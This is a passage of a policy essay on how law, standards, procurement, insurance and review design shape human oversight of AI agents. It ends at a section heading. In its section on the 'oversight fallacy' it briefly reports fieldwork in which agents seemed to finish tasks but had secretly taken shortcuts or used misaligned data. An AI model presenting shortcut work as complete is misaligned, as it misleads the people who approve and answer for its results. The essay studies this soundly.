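The accord does not require a human to approve any action by an AI agent. Under its most relevant provision, companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Duball adds that the staff responsible for oversight should have enough power to ensure this. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, similarly calls for monitoring so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". A developer could satisfy this with automated monitoring alone. The accord does not mention how many agents one person may supervise and places no duties on the shops, banks and employers that use the models.

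The accord is also much weaker than INPO or FINRA at restraining competitors. Each company chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and writes its own minimum standards, which may differ from its rivals'. The government announced no penalties. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead consumers with public promises, but Duball notes that Trump left it off a list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

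The accord could still become the basis for something stronger. In it, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. An outside auditor also makes a developer's conduct more visible, at least to its own board. If the companies let auditors publish comparable results, rivals could see who was cutting back, which would help with the condition the developers now meet least well.

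### Technical standards for agents

Technical standards can provide the precise description of good supervision that an industry body needs before it can inspect anyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency that writes standards but does not regulate companies, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols that connect agents to other software, and researches agents' security and identity.

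The work on identity is the most useful for oversight. If several agents share one employee's login, the company's records may not show which agent sent a payment or whether anyone authorized it. If each agent has its own credentials and a record of who gave it authority, an inspector can match the payment to an approval. But the initiative had no rule when it launched on which actions need approval or how long a review should take.

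ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, have worked on a standard for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was still a draft in early 2026. Its title calls it "guidance", which means it makes recommendations instead of setting requirements, so auditors cannot certify that a company complies. Auditors can certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, but that standard covers how a company manages AI in general. Two competitors can both earn the certificate by following a sound process for deciding how much to supervise their agents, even if one supervises far less than the other.

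NIST and ISO standards are not law by themselves, but they gain legal force when a contract requires them, a court uses them to decide what a careful company would have done, or a law refers to them. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a defense to a company that finds its own violation and substantially follows NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The EU's harmonized standards will have a stronger legal effect once they are finished.

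### What antitrust law allows rivals to agree

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, even agreements meant to improve safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Two shops could probably agree to use the same test for an agent's accuracy. If they also agreed to add $1.50 to every order to pay for human review, they would be fixing prices.

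In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to the one for limiting competition to protect human oversight of AI. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to hasty work and endanger the public. The Court held that an industry cannot defend an agreement to limit competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that if competition does cause unsafe work, Congress has to change the law.

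This is a problem for the agreements that might work best. In Gan's model of three AI labs, a shared limit on capability research reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than a minimum share of spending on safety. But an agreement among rivals to slow their research looks much more like a limit on output than a shared safety test does. A cap on decisions per reviewer would fall between the two, because it would improve review but also raise every member's costs.

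Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals on technical standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. A minimum standard for AI agents could become a maximum in the same way if rivals secretly agreed never to exceed it.

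Companies can also use standards to shut out a rival. When the National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring in 1980, makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be held liable under antitrust law. A large AI developer could similarly promote an oversight standard that only its own software meets.

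White House support would not protect the companies that signed the accord if their meetings led to an illegal agreement. Oil companies accused of fixing prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had encouraged them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that it made no difference if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because only Congress could grant immunity. Even if the current administration chose not to sue, state attorneys general and injured customers still could, and the customers could recover three times their losses.

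FINRA avoids much of this antitrust risk because Congress gave the SEC power over its rules, and the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law must sometimes yield to such supervision. State licensing boards have less protection. In 2015 the Court allowed an antitrust case against North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practicing dentists, which had ordered cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to close. The board had no immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. If AI developers controlled one of the private regulators that SB 813 proposed, California would probably have to review its decisions for it to be immune.

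## Conditions set by buyers and insurers

A large buyer can demand supervision that rival suppliers could not agree on among themselves without legal risk, because antitrust law rarely stops a single customer from choosing its own terms. Insurers can charge less for well-supervised agents or refuse to cover unsupervised ones. Buyers and insurers can do this without a new law, but they follow their own interests, and in 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer limits on autonomous AI.

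### When a buyer's condition spreads

Suppose a developer sells AI agents that handle casework to government agencies and private companies. The government agencies will buy an agent only if it has an approval screen and a log of its steps. Providing both costs the developer $4 million a year. The developer accepts the condition if government sales bring in $6 million a year before that cost, but gives up the government market if they bring in only $3 million.

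A developer that accepts a buyer's condition must decide whether to sell everyone the same product. Maintaining a second version without the screen and log costs another $1 million a year. The developer keeps two versions if private customers would pay $3 million a year more to avoid the extra steps, but sells only one if they would pay just $500,000 more. A condition is most likely to spread to other customers when the buyer accounts for a large share of sales and separate versions are expensive. With software, though, the developer can often put the screen in every copy and let each customer switch it off.

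In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, which required a low-power sleep mode. The government was the world's largest computer buyer, and manufacturers soon made the feature common. But when researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later inspected offices after hours, they found very few desktop computers in sleep mode.

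Buyers' conditions may help more by spreading expertise than by spreading product features. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared Californian cities that required green construction for their own buildings with similar cities that did not. In the cities with the requirement, private builders adopted the same green standard more often, and more local professionals became accredited in it. Government demand for people who can audit AI agents might similarly help private companies. But companies may have less reason to adopt oversight, because a green building can lower its owner's energy bills, while reviewing refunds that an agent refused mostly benefits customers.

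### American agencies' rules for their own AI

In April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, sent federal agencies two memoranda on AI. One, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. By default, AI counts as high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions in certain areas, such as judging benefit claims, screening job applicants or identifying criminal suspects. Adding a human overseer does not automatically take the AI out of the category.

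An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and invite feedback. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when appropriate, let people appeal a harmful decision to a human reviewer. The memorandum does not specify how many reviewers an agency needs or how long they must spend on a case. It also allows for prior approval sometimes being impracticable, such as when an automatic safety mechanism has to act at once.

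Agencies can avoid these requirements in several ways. An agency can conclude that a system's output is not a principal basis for its decisions because, for example, a caseworker relies mainly on other evidence. If the use is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, an official must explain that conclusion in writing. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

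The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. This makes waivers visible, but the officer has a reason to grant them because the officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The memorandum excludes AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards for high-impact AI.

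Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document their compliance, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, unless it has a waiver or exemption. Most agencies also publish a yearly list of their AI uses. In the 2024 lists, published under the Biden administration's earlier rules, agencies reported more than 1,700 uses and classified 227 as affecting rights or safety. Such lists can show which safeguards an agency reports, but not how well its caseworkers apply them. The independent reviewer who checks a system's impact assessment works for the agency but did not help develop the system.

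### What suppliers have to provide

The companion memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers buying AI. Its topics include performance monitoring and protection against dependence on one vendor, according to the Digital Government Hub's summary, *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Avoiding dependence helps oversight because an agency that cannot leave its supplier has little power to insist on a better approval system.

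The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, tried to write human oversight of AI into its contracts. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have required contractors to give the government a way to oversee an AI system, intervene and trace what it had done. An agent would have had to summarize its intermediate steps and decision points, giving reviewers more to check than the final answer. Agencies would still have decided how many reviewers to employ.

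The same draft weakened the limits suppliers could place on the use of their AI. It gave the government a license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. A supplier could therefore have provided a checkpoint without being able to require the government to use it.

After industry objections, GSA published a narrower version of its proposed AI contract clause in June. That version covered only large language models that process government data, and exempted models built into common commercial products (law firm Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It also limited the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. The final clause took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles,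 *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). GSA issued it as a deviation from its usual regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

The final clause combines notice of model changes, access to the new model, and tests that the buyer runs. The March draft proposed at least 30 days to evaluate a major new version. Thirty days would be long enough to measure how often a busy agent makes common mistakes, so an agency could decide whether its checkpoints still suited the new model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy this structure but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

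### Europe's model clauses

The EU has about 250,000 public authorities that buy goods and services, and few are large enough to dictate terms to a major AI company. In March 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated voluntary model contract clauses for AI. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act closely, including its human-oversight requirement, and a lighter version is meant for other systems.

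The American memorandum sets rules for how agencies supervise the AI they use, while the European clauses mainly bind the suppliers that sign them. A European city can use the clauses to require an approval screen before the Act's oversight duty takes effect, or for an agent that the Act does not treat as high-risk. Shared wording gives small buyers some of the power of a large one, because a supplier can meet many cities' demands with a single product. But a city in a hurry can leave the clauses out, so suppliers that offer less oversight can still find public customers.

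### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The ban on autonomous warfare in effect required human oversight, and it came from the supplier rather than the buyer.

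The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic failed. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

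On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as sabotage or spying. He also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

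The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted the concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and make military operations fail.

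On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the September ruling still stood.

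Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to protect a supplier's limits. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another company, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A supplier that insists on human oversight can therefore lose the contract to one that does not. The designation adds to the cost of refusal. Anthropic estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

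The Pentagon's side has a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a military fights. Limits written by suppliers also differ between companies and are hard to enforce. Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. But a contract that allows every lawful use protects people only as far as the law does. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. The argument that elected governments should decide is therefore a better reason to put limits into law than to have none.

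### How insurance can pay for a checkpoint

Suppose an online shop's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of leaking card details and causing $1 million in losses. Before its own expenses, an insurer would need to charge $20,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If a $6,000-a-year checkpoint on data exports halves the risk, the insurer can charge $10,000. The shop would then save $4,000 a year by adding the checkpoint.

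An uninsured shop with only $200,000 in assets has much less reason to add the checkpoint. It can't lose more than it owns, so the checkpoint cuts its expected loss only from $4,000 to $2,000. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since the premium and checkpoint together cost $16,000. Insurance can therefore support a minimum standard only if someone requires firms to buy it, as federal law does for nuclear plants and a large customer could do by contract. Insurance also does little about harm that rarely leads to claims, such as wrongly refused refunds.

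### Exclusions and policies for AI

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from coverage instead of basing premiums on how well it is supervised. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of management and professional liability policy.

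These exclusions apply equally to a shop that checks every refund and one that checks none. They may still make a large company more careful, because it will have to pay for its agents' mistakes itself, but a small company may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

Other insurers sell coverage designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, which includes controls on agents' use of tools. Such policies can reward safer agents. But an insurer has no reason to prefer a human check if software prevents the same losses more cheaply, so discounts for human approval may disappear as automated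 checks improve.

Some fraud insurance policies already cover a transfer to a fraudster only if the business first verified the payment instructions, for example by calling the supplier at a known number. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an insurer's refusal to pay a Florida title company that had not met such a condition. A business that lets an AI agent change suppliers' bank details without verification could lose coverage in the same way.

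### Whether insurers change what firms do

Cyber insurance shows how such conditions can fail. As losses from ransomware grew around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, saying the company had overstated its use of this protection. The company agreed to the cancellation, but Travelers discovered the problem only after a ransomware attack, so the condition did not prevent the loss. An insurer could make the same mistake by accepting a business's word that it has a screen for approving AI agents' actions.

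Anesthesia is a more encouraging precedent. In 1985 Harvard's teaching hospitals, prompted partly by their malpractice insurer's analysis of claims, required anesthesia staff to stay with patients throughout an operation and monitor them continuously. John Eichhorn, an anesthesiologist who helped write the standards, reported in 1989 that there had been 11 major anesthesia accidents among about a million relatively healthy patients at the hospitals since 1976, only one of them after the standards took effect. Eleven accidents are too few to prove that the standards worked, and monitoring equipment was improving at the same time, but the insurer did help change what the staff had to do.

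The Harvard institutions also owned their insurer, so it did not risk losing them to a less demanding rival. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* argues that competition often discourages insurers from working to prevent losses, because rivals can copy what they learn. Firms that use AI agents can choose among competing insurers, and coverage for agents is too new for claims data to show whether requiring human approval reduces losses.

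## When required human review makes outcomes better or worse

Crew rules, clinician review and checkpoints are meant to improve on what the machine would do alone, but they can also make outcomes worse, because a human reviewer can overrule correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Whether review helps depends on how often the machine is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell its mistakes from its correct decisions.

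### When a reviewer removes more errors than they add

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but overturns a share w of the correct outputs. Review then removes errors in d × e of all cases and adds errors in w × (1 − e), so it lowers the error rate only if d × e is greater than w × (1 − e).

The table shows what happens if the reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs:

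| Error rate without review | Errors removed | Errors added | Error rate with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.96% | 3.16% |

This reviewer breaks even when the agent's error rate is w/(d + w), or about 4.8%. Someone who improved the results of last year's agent can therefore worsen the results of this year's better agent without becoming any less careful. A law that requires review regardless of the error rate would keep that person in place.

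The formula treats all errors as equally costly. If a mistake that gets through costs L and a wrongly blocked action costs M, review helps when d × e × L is greater than w × (1 − e) × M. At a 2% error rate, the same reviewer is still useful if L is at least about 2.5 times M. Wrongly blocking a $50,000 transfer usually causes only a delay, while sending it to the wrong account may lose all the money, so this condition is consistent with requiring approval only for high-stakes actions. With small refunds, a wrong refusal costs the customer about as much as a wrong payment costs the shop, so counting errors is a fair guide.

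### How people and AI perform together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human reviewer does at a checkpoint.

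On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. A firm deciding whether to drop a reviewer needs to compare the combination with the AI alone. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Where the person was stronger, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46.

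Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from the same experiments, on both of which the AI was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. If they corrected, for example, 40% of the AI's mistakes, they must also have overturned about 20% of its correct answers. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

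Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

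The agreement between two almost separate sets of studies is good evidence that adding a person does not automatically improve an AI's decisions. It is weaker evidence about any particular workplace, because the results varied widely between experiments. In the newer set, people recruited from online task platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did, so trained reviewers might do better than the average suggests.

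Recent medical results make it more likely that the AI will outperform the human it works with. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that in a study published in Science in October 2026, the company's diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. In practice, though, a hospital would usually send the hardest cases to specialists, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that in an earlier Science study, which included real emergency cases, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors.

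Microsoft's study tested the AI and the doctors separately, so it did not measure how many of the AI's errors a reviewing doctor would catch or how many new ones the doctor would introduce. The AI misdiagnosed 17% of the hardest cases. At that rate, a doctor who caught 20% of the errors would improve accuracy only if they overturned fewer than about 4% of the correct diagnoses. Utah's agreement rates for AI prescription renewals are similarly limited because they measure how often doctors objected, not whether the doctors were right.

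A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let a random half use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Doctors with access to the model did barely better than those without it, with median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% and 74%, while the model alone scored about 92%. The doctors could consult the model as they liked, so the trial tested assistance more than human approval of the model's answers.

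### How automation bias lowers the catch rate

Automation bias directly lowers d. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, 59% of the students using it responded to the event, compared with 97% of those working without one. When the aid wrongly told them to act, about 65% did so, even though the gauges showed it was mistaken.

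Professionals are vulnerable too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten examples with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, and for 12 of these the researchers had made the suggestion wrong. Weighting the results by how often the suggestions were right gives an approximate overall score for each group:

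| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. Only the most experienced radiologists did even slightly better. They still caught fewer than half of the mistakes, although the researchers had set the error rate far higher than it would be in a product a hospital would buy.

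Rare mistakes are harder to notice. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A more accurate agent gives its reviewer fewer errors to find, and each one may be easier to miss. People who rarely see a target also raise fewer false alarms, so w may fall along with d. The effect on the break-even point is therefore uncertain.

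### How skills fade

A human review rule that works when a legislature adopts it may stop working as reviewers lose practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where AI began highlighting possible growths during some colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

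These were experienced doctors, and six percentage points is a large fall for such a short time. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the clinics performed many more colonoscopies after the change, so fatigue could explain part of the fall. Randomized trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas while the AI is running. The danger is greatest if the AI fails or misses something and a doctor who is now out of practice has to notice.

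In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation, because an operator who rarely does a job must take it over when it is hardest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who approves request after request stops paying close attention and gradually loses the expertise needed to judge them. If developers then train their models on those approvals, the next model could learn to repeat the mistakes that reviewers carelessly approved.

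This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how quickly reviewers of AI agents lose their skills. Competition could speed up the loss, because a firm that lets reviewers practice without the agent pays for extra hours of work that a rival can avoid.

### Critics of the human in the loop

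Companies that build AI agents have begun to criticize "human in the loop" oversight, in which a person must approve what a system does. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, said reviewers who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency. Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit from weaker approval rules, but the experiments on automation bias and rare targets support his claim.

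Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, raised a different objection in 2022 after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, yet the promise of it makes flawed systems seem acceptable. For example, an agency might adopt an unreliable tool for judging benefit claims because a caseworker will check its output. Green would require the agency to show in advance that the tool is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works, and then submit both justifications to public review.

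Green's proposal, like the American train crew rule, puts the burden of proof on the organization, but an agency would have to justify relying on a person, whereas a railroad has to justify removing one. The two requirements are compatible, because a regulator could ask for evidence of error rates with and without the reviewer before accepting either arrangement.

The reviewer can also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving and had cut each test car's crew from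 two people to one.

The driver was partly to blame, but the company had made the design and staffing decisions. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that users of AI agents could end up in the same position. In their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, some agents seemed to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A scientist who saw only the finished result could easily approve it and then be responsible for the error.

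### Designing review that catches errors

These criticisms apply most strongly to badly designed review, and most of the critics want to redesign it. Passi and Singh say overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. They also want employers to give reviewers enough time, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognize fatigue, and building in deliberate pauses before important decisions.

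Planted errors can keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback. If one agent decision in 1,000 is wrong, planting 20 wrong decisions among every 1,000 raises the error rate that reviewers see to about 2%. The software must block any planted action that a reviewer approves.

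The employer can also use planted errors to estimate d. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 30% and 50%. To estimate w, the employer also needs independent experts to recheck a sample of the decisions that reviewers overturned. Neither measurement covers kinds of mistakes nobody thought to plant.

Feedback may help reviewers learn when to trust an agent. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the papers behind the 2024 results and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. When participants received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcomes, people working with AI tended to do better than either alone. When they received explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. These results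 come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments might explain the pattern.

Reviewing fewer cases leaves more time for each. An employee at an online shop with 960 refund requests a day could spend 144 minutes reviewing all of them for nine seconds each, or 48 of them for three minutes each. If a new fault affects 5% of decisions, a random sample of 48 has a 91% chance of including at least one affected decision. If the fault affects one decision in 1,000, the chance is 5%. Sampling finds common faults quickly, but it does not stop a rare mistake from taking effect.

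People and agents can also divide the work instead of both deciding the same case. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and agents did better when each handled different parts of a task, though it cautions that this does not prove the division of labor was the cause. The shop's agent might handle routine refunds alone and pass unusual claims to an employee, who would decide them without first seeing the agent's answer. A law that requires a person to approve every decision would leave the employee less time for those claims.

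### Failures that average accuracy hides

An agent can be more accurate than a person on average and still need someone to monitor it. Suppose the shop's agent is wrong on 1% of its 350,400 requests a year, or about 3,500 times. One day a supplier changes the format of its order records, and the agent gets all 960 requests wrong. Its accuracy for the year falls only from 99% to about 98.7%, and a test on a few hundred ordinary requests would almost certainly miss the problem. An employee who noticed after 50 cases could prevent the other 910 errors.

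Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes because they share a model, while employees are more likely to make different ones. A person can also catch another person's error, as the simulator study of lone pilots showed. The meta-analyses of human and AI performance provide little evidence about this benefit, because the experiments measured average results on tasks researchers had chosen in advance.

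A human decision does not reliably prevent a machine's error from causing harm, as two military cases show. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right, as the system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. Its crew, trained to trust the largely automatic system, fired and killed both airmen. Petrov's reason for doubt came from outside the system, but a reviewer who sees only an AI agent's own summary has no such independent check.

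Some people who lose a job or a welfare benefit may reasonably want an explanation from a person who can reconsider the decision and answer for it, even if human decisions are no more accurate. This is a stronger reason for a right of appeal than for human approval of every action, because an appeal gives the reviewer a specific case and a reason to examine it closely. The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, or they again become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision they could not control.

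### Regulating outcomes and responsibility

Another approach is to hold a firm responsible for what its agents do and let it decide how to supervise them. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. Similarly, at Amazon, whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for any outage it causes. The company gives each agent its own identity and records whom the agent is acting for.

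British regulators have applied the same principle to consumer agents. On October 30, 2026, the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the forum said in an earlier paper that an agent's autonomy does not change an organization's legal responsibility. When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain in November, the competition regulator, the CMA (2026), said existing consumer law covered it, including the duties to treat people fairly and not to mislead them.

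The regulators still see a role for human control. According to the law firm Wiggin, businesses asked for rules that regulate outcomes, but the forum also suggested that agents prominently ask users to renew their consent during a task.

A rule about outcomes lets firms use whichever safeguard works best. Human approval of every refund costs the shop $1,440 a day. If an automated check that costs $50 a day catches just as many mistakes, the shop can use that instead and save $1,390 a day. A rule about outcomes also avoids requiring human review where it makes a system worse.

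Outcome regulation works only if the firm bears the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly refuses ten $40 refunds a day, and an automated check costing $50 a day would prevent half of these refusals. If the shop must pay for every wrong refusal, the check saves it $200 a day and is worth buying. If the shop pays only when customers complain, and only one in ten does, the check saves it $20 a day and the shop will do without it. A regulator could make the shop pay ten times as much for each proven mistake, or audit a random sample of refusals. Without either, outcome regulation leaves the original competitive pressure in place.

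Firms also need to know what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, reminded firms that their duties remain with the business and its senior managers. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that, less than a week earlier, Rundle had complained that the regulator's findings on good practice did little to clarify its expectations. The Financial Stability Board has been consulting since June on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). Such guidance becomes more like a rule about supervision as it gets more specific.

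Holding executives personally accountable puts pressure on people with more power than a reviewer, but it works slowly. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to manage the bank's main technology supplier adequately. TSB could compensate its customers in the meantime because most of the harm was financial.

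### When harm cannot be undone

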